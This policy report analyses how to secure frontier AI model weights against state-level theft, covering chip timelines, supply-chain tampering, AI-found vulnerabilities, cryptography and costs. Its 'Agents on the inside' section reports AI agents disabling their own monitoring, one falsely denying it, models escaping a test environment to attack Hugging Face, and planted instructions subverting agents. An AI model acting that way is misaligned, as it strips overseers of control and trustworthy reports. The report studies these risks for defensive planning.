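Chip designers have to include most of these protections before tapeout, when the completed design goes to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop, and they list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

A leading processor typically takes three to four years from early architecture to volume production. Simpler chips can take much less time. Google said it designed, built and deployed its first TPU, which was far less complex than today's accelerators, in 15 months. Changes to an existing design can also take less time. Google researchers told Intel about Meltdown, a serious processor flaw, in June 2017, and Intel launched server chips with a hardware fix 22 months later, in April 2019.

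Production takes a large part of that time. Nvidia said in August 2025 that it had taped out the chips for Rubin, and by August 2026 Nvidia was describing the Vera Rubin rack as in full production. The latest date for agreeing on a feature is therefore

agreement = first use − (design + production + installation)

A new feature would take 36 to 42 months, assuming 18 to 24 months from a fixed requirement to tapeout, 12 months from tapeout to volume production, and six months to deliver, install and test the racks. If a vendor can instead modify an existing design as quickly as Intel did, the total is 28 months, including the same six months for installation.

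| Type of change | Total time | Deadline for use by January 2029 | Deadline for use by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New feature in a new design | 36–42 months | July 2025 to January 2026 | June to December 2026 |
| Change to an existing design | 28 months | September 2026 | August 2027 |

For developers that want SL5 at the start of 2029, the deadline for a major new chip feature has already passed, and for the end of 2029 it is about now. Chipmakers don't publish their internal schedules, so these estimates could be off by several months. They also assume that the first version of the chip works. In 2024, Nvidia's Blackwell chips were delayed by a production flaw that the company had to correct.

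Signal Integrity Journal quotes Nvidia on its "annual cadence" of new AI systems. Each system takes more than a year to design, so several generations are in development at once. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap scheduled Feynman, the architecture after Rubin, for 2028, so its main features are probably close to settled. A requirement that misses one generation may get into the next, about a year later. The same deadlines apply to the signature methods built into a chip, some of which may have to withstand quantum computers.

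Stronger tamper protection will probably take longest. Nevo wants the US government to share anti-tamper technology with commercial chip designers, which it has so far been reluctant to do, and to fund research until new protections work at least in a realistic test environment. On the schedule above, a protection that reached that stage in 2028 would get into data centers around 2031.

Developers can make some improvements without new chips, such as verifying larger bundles of operations, turning on protective settings, and keeping their master keys in separate devices. They also don't have to replace all their accelerators, because the standard's chip requirements apply only inside the weight enclaves. A company could put its newest racks there and use older ones for work that doesn't involve the protected weights.

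### What inspection can't find

Even a well-designed chip is unsafe if someone tampers with it on the way to the data center. TSMC of Taiwan makes the leading accelerators for Nvidia, AMD and Google. The fast memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and from Micron, an American company with factories in several countries. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the servers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere. Many smaller parts, such as circuit boards and power supplies, come from China.

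Guo and Tomlinson say intense demand for AI hardware has left this supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. The SL5 Standard calls for several suppliers of critical parts where feasible. A developer can use several suppliers for network equipment, but buying accelerators from both Nvidia and AMD would still leave it dependent on TSMC.

Tampering can also happen in transit. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed NSA staff opening shipments of Cisco network equipment and adding surveillance implants before sending the equipment on to customers. Other capable states could do the same. Nevo therefore wants the government to trace AI components from the factory to the data center, including their shipping routes and the places where people handle them.

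Under the standard, a developer keeps an inventory of its suppliers, passes its security requirements down to subcontractors, and buys from approved manufacturers to avoid counterfeits. It inspects critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before use and periodically afterward. For accelerators, it tests a sample from each delivery. Testers try to read protected memory from the host and to load unsigned firmware, and they check that the chip's attestation is valid.

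These tests are good at catching crude fakes and features that don't work, but much less good at catching targeted tampering. Suppose a spy service alters ten accelerators in a delivery of 100,000, and the developer tests 1,000 chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes even one altered chip is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

Testing every chip would solve the sampling problem but might still miss a hidden circuit that responds only to a secret signal. A Blackwell chip has 208 billion transistors, and comparing them with the original design means taking the chip apart, which destroys it. Guo and Tomlinson note that many chips with accidental defects already get past factory tests. A defect hidden by an expert should be even harder to find.

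Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other protection. The US government's Trusted Foundry program approves secure manufacturers, but private companies can use it only when they work for the government.

*2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) proposes a way to rely less on the factories that make the most advanced chips. Many modern processors combine several smaller chips, called chiplets, on a shared base. A trusted American factory could make that base with older, cheaper technology and build in monitors that check all traffic between the chiplets. However, *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* points out that an untrusted factory could compromise a central security chiplet, and that malicious chiplets might evade its limited monitoring. Making the base in a trusted factory addresses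 the risk of factory tampering better than the risk of evasion. The approach would also require a new chip design, so it would probably come too late for 2029.

A back door in an accelerator doesn't necessarily let a thief copy the model, because the data still has to get out. If the enclave has no outside connection and a hardware limit on outgoing data, an altered accelerator can't send out terabytes. It could still leak a key, corrupt a training run or help an insider. The device that enforces the limit would then matter more than any accelerator. It can be fairly simple, so a trusted factory could make it with older technology, and engineers could inspect it more thoroughly than a GPU.

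### Can guards make up for weak chips?

Physical security can partly make up for the chips' weaknesses. The 2025 attacks need someone to install equipment on a server, and Sakurai notes that a tightly guarded data center makes this much harder. A developer that owns the building, sends technicians in pairs and checks every delivery gets much of the protection that the chips don't provide. Confidential computing was designed largely for customers who don't trust the company hosting their data, and a developer with its own data center doesn't have that problem in the same form.

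Guards can't protect a server they don't control, however. A spy could buy a genuine machine on the open market, extract its attestation key, and use the key to make a computer elsewhere look trustworthy. If the developer's system sent that computer the weights and the key to decrypt them, the spy could steal them without anyone entering the data center. Sakurai proposes that the developer issue a certificate for each processor it owns and reject processors without one. In tests, checking a certificate took about five milliseconds. Intel offers a similar system for its processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud providers. Even without certificates, an isolated weight enclave would prevent most such thefts because it never sends weights to an unknown machine over a network.

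These certificates don't help against an insider with access to the developer's own machines, or against hardware that was compromised before it arrived. Sakurai leaves both cases to the organization that owns the machines. Both are hard to rule out in a large AI data center, where parts fail every day and technicians constantly open servers. A developer could reduce the risk by replacing whole sealed units in the data hall and repairing them elsewhere under supervision. It could also destroy failed accelerators on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer, since they may still contain secret keys.

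A site that relies on guards to protect its chips also falls short of RAND's SL5 benchmark, because a chip that is safe only while guards keep everyone away doesn't count as one of the benchmark's eight independent layers. Good guards may still be enough to stop a particular theft, but one bribed technician could defeat both the building's security and the chip's.

Guards are also a poor substitute if they work for someone else. A developer that rents space relies on the landlord's staff for the physical protection that Intel and AMD assume is in place. Given the chips likely to be available in 2029, a developer would do better to keep its most sensitive model in a building it controls, even if it rents computers for everything else.

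## Do stronger AI systems help the attacker or the defender?

A developer that orders chips and buildings now for use in 2029 has to protect them against the spies of 2029, who will have much better AI than today's spies. RAND defines SL5 by what the most capable states can do, and Thiergart and colleagues keep that definition in the SL5 Standard. The measures listed for SL5 are only an estimate of what would stop such a state. If AI makes spies more capable, a developer could implement all the measures and still not meet the definition. If AI helps defenders more than spies, some of the measures may be unnecessary.

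Progress in AI affects some security measures more than others. Some work only while the attacker doesn't know something, such as a flaw in a program or a mathematical shortcut for breaking a cipher, and stronger AI can discover these. Others depend on physical limits. If a cable can carry only four gigabytes a day, even a very capable attacker can't send more through it, though AI might help the attacker compress the weights further.

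Weaker attackers probably gain the most from flaws that AI finds. RAND gave crime syndicates a 20 to 40 percent chance of success with zero-days at scale and the top states more than 80 percent. A gang with good AI might therefore begin to approach a state's capability, while a top state would gain less because it already had many zero-days. But RAND's scores assume an ordinary company with weak defenses. Against a site built to SL5, even a top state could improve its chances a lot.

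### What attackers gained in 2026

Researchers and companies recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but because the total has more than doubled, that share amounts to roughly 1,400 flaws so far in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025.

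The count includes only reported flaws, so it partly measures good work by defenders and leaves out the zero-days that states keep secret. When a defender fixes a flaw, any state secretly relying on it loses it. But a state with 50 zero-days that lost 80 percent of them this way would still have ten, and could use AI to look for more.

Officials and companies expect AI-powered cyberattacks to get worse soon. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quotes a June statement from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand): "The timeline is not years, it is months." In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, wrote in an open letter that there was "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" (story excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic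 issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Unlike the intelligence agencies, some of these companies sell security products.

Senator Mark Warner told a Banking Committee hearing on June 11 that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA. If that is literally true, it casts serious doubt on how well SL5 would protect model weights, because RAND's benchmark for SL5 is the protection of Top Secret information.

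There are reasons to doubt that Warner's account is literally true. He was repeating what someone else had told him, and the NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a narrower claim from an unnamed official, that Mythos found vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability is easier than using it to break in. It is unclear from either account which systems the testers chose, how much they helped Mythos, or what access it started with. Classified networks have no intended connection to the internet, so the testers probably gave Mythos access from inside. If so, the test showed how far an intruder can get once inside, which is still worrying, but not whether Mythos could cross the air gap.

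That month, more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." They wanted the government to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down the danger. If they were right, other models could do similar things, which makes Warner's story less remarkable as evidence about Mythos but more worrying for the security of classified systems.

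### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

Defenders can use the same skill. A model reads a program's source code, suggests where it might fail, and writes a test to check. If the test makes the program fail, the program's maintainers can use it to verify the flaw. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

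Most software developers have fewer staff than Microsoft to fix flaws. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that AI has found in other people's programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. So only about 4 percent of these flaws had a recorded fix. The ledger may be missing some fixes, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

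Fixing a flaw takes more work than finding it. Someone has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and then every user has to install it. AI can help write the patch, but it can't make a hospital restart its servers to install it. The patch also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes into working attacks this way before users had the update.

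AI could make it affordable to rewrite old software in safer languages, which removes whole classes of flaws. In C and C++, the languages of most operating systems, a programmer's mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory the program should not access. Rust and similar languages prevent most of these mistakes before the program runs. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent, mainly because its engineers wrote new code in safer languages. Rewritten software would still contain logic errors, such as checking the wrong person's permission.

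The strongest method is a machine-checked proof, in which a computer verifies that a program meets an exact specification in every possible case. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. Little software has been proved this way because the work takes so much labor. But SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) calls frontier models "astonishingly good" at hard mathematics, and much of the work of proving software is similar. RAND already calls for formal proofs of key components at SL5, and AI may reduce the labor enough to make them practical.

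A proof covers only what its specification describes. If the specification omits an attacker's ability to time the program's responses, the proof won't rule out a leak through timing. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described, and the memory attacks of 2025 and 2026 violated that assumption.

### Does an enclave escape the backlog?

The code inside a weight enclave could be much easier to secure than the software in Anthropic's ledger. The standard allows only the minimum necessary software there, and all of it must be tested and signed. The developer writes or controls much of that code, so it can patch flaws there without waiting for a volunteer to accept the change. Before the enclave opens, the developer can also use its best model to search the code for vulnerabilities, and can spend more on that search than any ordinary software project could justify.

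Repeated audits leave fewer flaws in code if programmers stop changing it. Suppose the code has 1,000 flaws and each audit finds 80 percent of those that remain. After three audits, eight are left, and after four, one or two. If programmers add 50 new flaws between audits, the number never falls much below 12, no matter how many audits the developer runs. Real audits would do worse, because a second audit with the same model tends to miss the same flaws as the first. A state with a stronger model might find those flaws.

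Little of the software in a training enclave would be small or frozen, though. Training a frontier model requires an operating system, chip drivers, compilers and large libraries of mathematical code. Linux alone has tens of millions of lines of code, thousands of times as many as the seL4 microkernel. Chip vendors keep some of the firmware secret, so a developer can't repair it or fully inspect it. Researchers also keep changing the training code to improve the model.

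Nor can the developer refuse to update, even though updates can be disruptive. On November 17, 2026, the NSA's classified network began to fail, and by that evening the agency had closed its headquarters to most employees. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton linked the outage to the patching of PHP, a common programming language for websites. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) adds that nobody had said publicly whether a person or an AI found the underlying flaw. The NSA has some of the best security engineers in the world, yet a routine fix on a closed network still caused several days of disruption.

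An enclave that only runs a finished model has a better chance, since its software can stay the same for months. The simple device that caps outgoing data has the best chance, because engineers could write its software in a few thousand lines, prove it correct and leave it unchanged.

### What the encryption warning means for weights

On December 2, 2026, the NSA told operators of classified and military systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It did so partly because AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (NSA, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said that the weaknesses are mathematical, so no software patch removes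 them, and that they don't affect the new post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

Neither the companies nor the government named the weakened methods. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) tries to identify them from the NSA's detailed guidance. The guidance tells operators to look for several methods, including the most widely used elliptic curves, which protect much of the web with 256-bit keys. It accepts a larger curve, P-384, and the older RSA method as stopgaps. The paper concludes that the 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, and that the attack needs no quantum computer.

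This inference is careful, but it is not proof. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) points out that none of the listed methods is approved for US national security systems, so the list may partly restate existing policy. However, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) relays a report from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who heard from a reliable source that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken. Cryptographers call a method broken when any attack takes less effort than expected, even if the attack is still far from practical. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

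The warning is less serious for stored weights than it sounds, because developers encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher, usually AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt the data. Machines use elliptic curves and RSA to agree on a key over an unsecured connection and to check signatures.

AI has made some progress against AES too. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES-128 that uses seven of the usual ten rounds of scrambling. The attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of text chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the target's key. A 10-terabyte model contains only about 2³⁹ blocks, none of them chosen by the thief. The security of a stolen disk depends mainly on how the developer protects the key. If the developer encrypted the key using elliptic-curve cryptography, a thief who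 copied the disk and the encrypted key could keep both until an attack on elliptic curves became practical.

Links between sites are more exposed, since states already record encrypted traffic, hoping to decrypt it later. SMBlog observes that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, so it must worry about attacks that are decades away. Weights go out of date much faster. A thief who recorded a transfer in 2026 might get an automated researcher that nobody else had if they decrypted it in 2028, but by 2032 they would probably get a model worse than the free ones available. Developers should therefore worry most about attacks that become practical within a year or two.

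The SL5 Standard's paired encryptors offer less protection here than they seem to, because a single mathematical discovery could defeat both if they use the same elliptic curve. A developer could use a post-quantum method in one device and an unrelated method in the other. For a few fixed sites, it could also replace public-key methods with symmetric keys sent by courier, since couriers already carry the disks.

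An attacker who can forge signatures could get malicious code accepted in the enclave or make a fake machine pass attestation, but couldn't unlock old recordings. Intel's attestation for confidential computing relies on P-256, while AMD's and Nvidia's use the larger P-384. The NSA warned that the signature methods built into firmware and chips may be impossible to update later, so buyers who choose badly may have to replace the hardware. A server that a developer installs in 2027 could still be running in 2030.

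The replacement encryption methods may also need replacing. Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, has no practical use today, but the company said the work lowered long-term confidence in one kind of lattice. CyberScoop reported that in July Mythos Preview had helped find a shortcut that halved the effective key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based candidate for a future standard. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) describes the usual answer, "cryptographic agility", which means building systems so that their owners can quickly swap one method for another. This conflicts with freezing the enclave's code, because the developer has to leave a way to change the encryption and then protect it from attackers.

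Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Federal agencies have until 2030 to protect key exchange on their most important systems and until 2031 for signatures. The companies' haste is some evidence that they take the problem seriously, though they know much more about it than the public does.

According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the research, and they replied that other countries' laboratories would make the same discoveries. Soghoian cites a later Reuters report that the NSA had already shut the research down and wanted security clearances for any work that continued. A thief who took the model's weights might not need the research notes, because the model could find the weakness again.

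### Agents on the inside

Developers now use AI agents to write code, run experiments and manage computers. This work requires access to source code, internal tools and large clusters, which the agents often get faster than a new employee would. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct kind of insider. They expect the defenses against spies to cover much of the problem, but version 0.1 of their standard has no measures specifically for such models.

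OpenAI disclosed two cases in October 2026 in which its AI agents had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and one falsely denied what it had done. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A foreign intruder can exploit an unmonitored server whether or not the agent that caused the gap meant any harm.

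Models can also get through a connection that their developers left open on purpose. When OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied their test environment with approved packages, as *AI Hacking Theater and the Crypto-Agility Wake-Up Call* explains. The staging area of an SL5 network has a similar job, so it needs protection against attacks from inside the network as well as from outside.

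A spy service can take years to recruit a human insider, but a single document might be enough to subvert an AI agent. If a state can get hostile instructions into a web page, a software library or a training file, any agent that reads them may follow them, without a spy having to meet anyone. Copies of a model also tend to have the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all of them, whereas bribing one engineer doesn't compromise the others.

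Using two copies of one AI model to approve operations on the weights undermines the two-person rule. If two employees each have a 1 percent chance of being corrupt and don't influence each other, the chance that both are corrupt is 1 in 10,000. If two copies of a model each have a 1 percent chance of wrongly approving an operation, the chance that both do could be close to 1 percent, because whatever fools one will probably fool the other. At least one approval for any operation on the weights should come from a person or from a model with different training.

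Rare errors also add up. If 10,000 AI agents each take 1,000 actions a day and one action in a million breaks a security rule, the company has ten violations a day to investigate. A spy's deliberate violation would be hard to pick out among them.

AI agents have some advantages over human insiders. A developer can log everything an agent does, test it in thousands of staged situations before trusting it, and limit its access to a single task. An agent can't carry a disk out of the building, and a spy service can't coerce it by threatening its family. If agents replaced most of the staff who now need access to the weights, a spy service would have fewer people to bribe. Whether this makes the weights safer depends on how hard the agents are to deceive.

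### Attack first, defense later?

Many security specialists expect AI to favor attackers at first and defenders in the end. The case for an early advantage is strong because an attacker needs only one working route and can use it the day it appears, while a defender has to repair old software, replace equipment and persuade other organizations to do the same. The 4 percent fix rate in Anthropic's ledger shows how slow repairs can be, and no repair can protect traffic that has already been intercepted.

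Defenders may eventually gain the advantage because a fixed program has a finite number of flaws. The defender has the source code, can search it for as long as it likes, and keeps the benefit of every repair. If it rewrites enough of the code and proves it correct, an attacker might have nothing left to find. But people keep writing new software, and AI lets them write it much faster, so the total number of flaws may not fall for a long time. The argument is strongest for code that developers keep small and stop changing.

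An enclave could therefore reach the period when AI favors the defender years before the rest of the economy. A developer can build it without old equipment and has a stronger model than most attackers. In UK AISI's tests, open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and a developer can extend its lead by using its own model before release. That is long enough to find and fix flaws in its own code but far too short to get a new chip, so a hardware flaw that AI discovers in 2028 would probably still be there in 2030. A state that steals the developer's newest model gets the same tool at the same time, so weak protection today also reduces the lead that future defenses depend on.

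Extra layers are the best protection against attackers improving faster than expected. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting through any one layer, and AI raises it to 50 percent. With the four independent layers that RAND wants at SL4, the attacker's overall chance rises from 0.01 percent to about 6 percent. With the eight layers of SL5, it rises only to 0.4 percent. This holds only if the layers are independent, which AI makes harder to achieve. Eight layers of software may all fail together if one model can read them all or if they all rely on one elliptic curve. A mix of proven code, hardware limits, locked doors and human approval is much less likely to fail all at once.

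## Who would pay, and would it slow developers down?

Every extra layer of protection takes a developer money and time, while much of the benefit goes to other people. If a state steals a model and uses it to attack power grids, the developer loses some business, but the victims suffer most of the harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a back door in a company's AI systems to use in a future war. The back door doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime.

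Competition makes this worse, because an American developer that spent enough to stop China's best hackers would risk falling behind its American rivals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that published Nevo's essay, called the result a market failure in 2025.

An example with two equally good developers, A and B, shows how these two problems differ. Suppose each would earn 50 if it spent nothing on security and nobody stole from it. Top-level security costs a developer 8. If only one developer pays for it, that developer also loses 6 in business to its faster competitor. A developer without top-level security suffers a theft that costs it 5. The public suffers 40 if a thief gets either model, because both are equally useful.

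| | A's profit | B's profit | Harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has top-level security | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| Only A has it | 36 | 51 | 40 |
| Only B has it | 51 | 36 | 40 |
| Both have it | 42 | 42 | 0 |

A earns 9 more without the security, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So neither pays for it, although everyone together would be 34 better off if both did. If only one company pays, the public gains nothing in this example, because the thief takes the other company's model.

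An agreement between the two developers wouldn't solve this, since each earns 45 if neither has security and only 42 if both do. If a theft cost a developer 12 instead of 5, each would earn 38 if neither had security, so each would prefer that both had it. But each could still gain 2 by breaking the agreement. A developer would pay for security on its own only if a theft cost it more than 14, the sum of the security bill and the lost business.

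The numbers are invented, but they show what a government could change. It could reduce the cost of security by supplying some of it, hold both companies to the same rules so that neither loses business to the other, or make developers liable for more of the harm from a theft. If a model could automate AI research, its developer would probably lose more from a theft, since much of the model's value would come from no one else having it. But the developer would also lose more by slowing down, so its incentive to protect the weights might not be any stronger.

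At least one leading developer has asked governments for a common rule. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged them to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would help a company that expects to spend more on security, because its competitors would have to do the same.

### What would it cost?

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites, owned by the government and run with private partners, would cost tens of billions of dollars. America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A $30 billion program would be less than 5 percent of that. Nevo's figure also appears to cover whole sites, not just their security, and developers would have to build much of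 that capacity anyway.

Delay could cost a developer more than shielding or guards. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. Opening it a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of that value, more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost. A three-month delay would cost about $178 million. A security feature that cost $200 million but caused no delay would be cheaper than a free one that delayed the opening by six months.

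The model covers delay from any cause. Training a frontier model now takes more than 100 megawatts, and if the loss grows in proportion to size, a one-gigawatt site would lose about $5.5 billion by opening a year late. The developer would also train its next models later and could lose customers as a result. Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the trends more than any specific figure.

Extra staff are cheap by comparison. If two-person rules doubled the number of technicians at a site from 100 to 200, and each technician cost $200,000 a year, the developer would pay another $20 million a year. Slow approvals could cost more if they left chips idle. The 100-megawatt site in the Carnegie model earns nearly $200 million a month when full, so leaving 5 percent of its capacity unused would cost about $120 million a year.

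### What would researchers lose?

No frontier developer has worked under SL5, so nobody has measured how much it would slow AI research. Braun's warnings about unhappy staff and stalled experiments are predictions. The nearest measurements come from ordinary software companies. In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly than other teams, and that their changes failed just as often.

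This was a correlation in survey data, and those approvals were meant to catch mistakes, not spies. The correlation still suggests that a developer should let automated tests and a close colleague check most code, rather than a distant committee. Thiergart and colleagues allow this by letting each company decide which actions, other than operations on the weights, need two people's approval.

The air gap would affect nearly everything a researcher does. Someone working on the SL5 Network couldn't search the web, install a software package, ask an outside AI service for help or check a failed experiment from home. To go online, they would need a second computer in an area with no path to the protected network, and anything they wanted to bring across would have to pass screening.

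Requiring signed code would slow short experiments far more than long ones. Suppose testing and signing take three hours. A one-hour experiment would then take four hours, so a researcher who could run eight in a working day, one after another, would manage only two. A 45-hour training run would take 48 hours, only 7 percent longer. Debugging and interpretability research would be slowed most because they consist largely of short experiments. Better automated tests could shorten the wait, and researchers could do other work while they wait.

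Isolation doesn't always prevent fast research. The scientists who designed the atomic bomb at Los Alamos lived behind a fence and had their mail censored, yet they tested a bomb 27 months after the laboratory opened. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, insisted that they be free to discuss the work among themselves. That openness probably sped up the project, though it also helped Klaus Fuchs learn what he passed to the Soviet Union. Los Alamos, however, did not have to compete for staff with employers offering the same work with fewer restrictions.

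A developer could weigh the slowdown against the lead it might lose to a thief. If security slows research by 10 percent, the developer loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, the security is worth the slowdown once it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 15 percentage points. At a 30 percent slowdown, the security would have to cut that chance by 45 points.

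If security slows a developer down, all of its competitors gain, but preventing a theft holds back only the thief. A company whose closest competitor is also American could therefore refuse security measures that would benefit the United States as a whole.

### Prepare now, switch on later

Developers could avoid most of this cost by following the SL5 Task Force's plan to start now on the preparations that take longest and impose the full restrictions only when a model warrants them. Nevo, who wants the government to help create the same option, argues that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress. This is mostly right, though the preparations still take money and engineers that a company could use for something else.

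The six months allowed for the switch make it hard to time. Suppose a developer thinks an automated researcher is equally likely to arrive on any date from a year before its best guess to a year after. To have a 90 percent chance of being ready, the developer must finish the switch almost ten months before its best guess, and so start nearly 16 months before. On average, its staff would then work under full restrictions for about ten months before the automated researcher arrived. If the restrictions slowed work by 10 percent, the developer would lose about a month of progress.

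A month's delay is a small sacrifice to protect a model that could decide a race. But the delay is certain, the theft might never happen, and competitors may be releasing new models that year. Managers in that position can easily persuade themselves to put off the security work for another quarter.

Under the SL5 Standard, each company sets the capability thresholds that determine which of its models need SL5. A company can therefore delay paying for the switch to SL5 by setting a high threshold or by judging that a borderline model falls just short. Borderline cases are likely, since Anthropic already found it hard in February 2026 to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research.

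*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have government agencies, rather than companies, define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as agencies already do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, and they would need to see unreleased models and internal research to do this well.

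A less intrusive proposal is to require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for in October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Disclosure would make it harder for a company to build an automated researcher without outsiders noticing, though it wouldn't make any company adopt SL5.

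Another risk is that an untested option may fail. A developer could move one model and a small team into the full regime for a month each year to find out which tools break and which rules people ignore. Nevo also wants the government to start with small pilot sites that can run finished models but can't do their initial training. In an emergency, these sites could house a model whose importance becomes clear only after training.

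A pilot site would help a company that decided too late, because moving finished weights to an existing site should take much less than six months. But the move couldn't undo an earlier theft, and a small site might not have enough chips to run an automated researcher at full scale.

### What government could supply

Some of what SL5 requires is hard or impossible for a company to buy. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* acknowledged in June 2026 that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence.

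| Support | What it adds | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Warnings about particular foreign operations | Staff need clearances to hear the details |
| Red teams (testers who attack the system) | Attacks as skilled as a real state's | The testers learn how to break in |
| Clearances | Checks of records that employers can't see | They exclude nearly all foreign citizens |
| Classified hardware protection | Better defenses against tampering | Sharing it could reveal how it works |
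| Secure sites | Buildings, guards and counterintelligence | The government gains control over the model |

Nevo proposes that the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command run red-team exercises every quarter, using zero-days, physical break-ins and social engineering. The testers would also start with an employee's credentials, to see how far a disloyal employee could get. Companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly.

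The Cipher Brief's opinion piece suggests putting one federal agency in charge of helping AI developers and setting up a center where companies share information about attacks. It also recommends that officials learn what unreleased models can do, because otherwise Chinese hackers might know more about them than American leaders do.

The government could also help developers build faster instead of giving them cash. IFP proposed special zones for AI clusters of at least five gigawatts, where companies would get faster permits and help with financing power plants in return for strong security. Based on the Carnegie figures, opening a five-gigawatt site one year earlier would be worth about $27 billion, if the gain is proportional to the site's size. That is similar to Nevo's estimate for government-owned sites.

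Phillips-Robins and colleagues oppose energy subsidies and tax cuts for such a lucrative industry, but they think governments can offer faster approval in exchange for better security. This works only if officials can shorten the wait and are willing to withdraw the benefits from a company that neglects its security.

### What US law and policy provide

At the end of 2026, the United States has no general federal standard for protecting model weights. The main federal policy is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order aims to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but it doesn't specify how well a developer must guard its weights. It sets up a voluntary framework through which the government can examine a powerful model for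 up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The order sets security conditions for the government's access but none for the developer's own systems.

The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, based on their hacking ability. This test isn't designed to identify an automated researcher, although a model that is good at hacking may well be good at research too. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still hadn't published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

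Companies pushed hard against delay during bargaining over the executive order. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that a draft from May allowed 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. If companies object to weeks of testing, they are unlikely to volunteer for months of restricted research. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House has also worked with companies on confidential safety measures, and lawmakers have criticized its approach as "ad-hoc."

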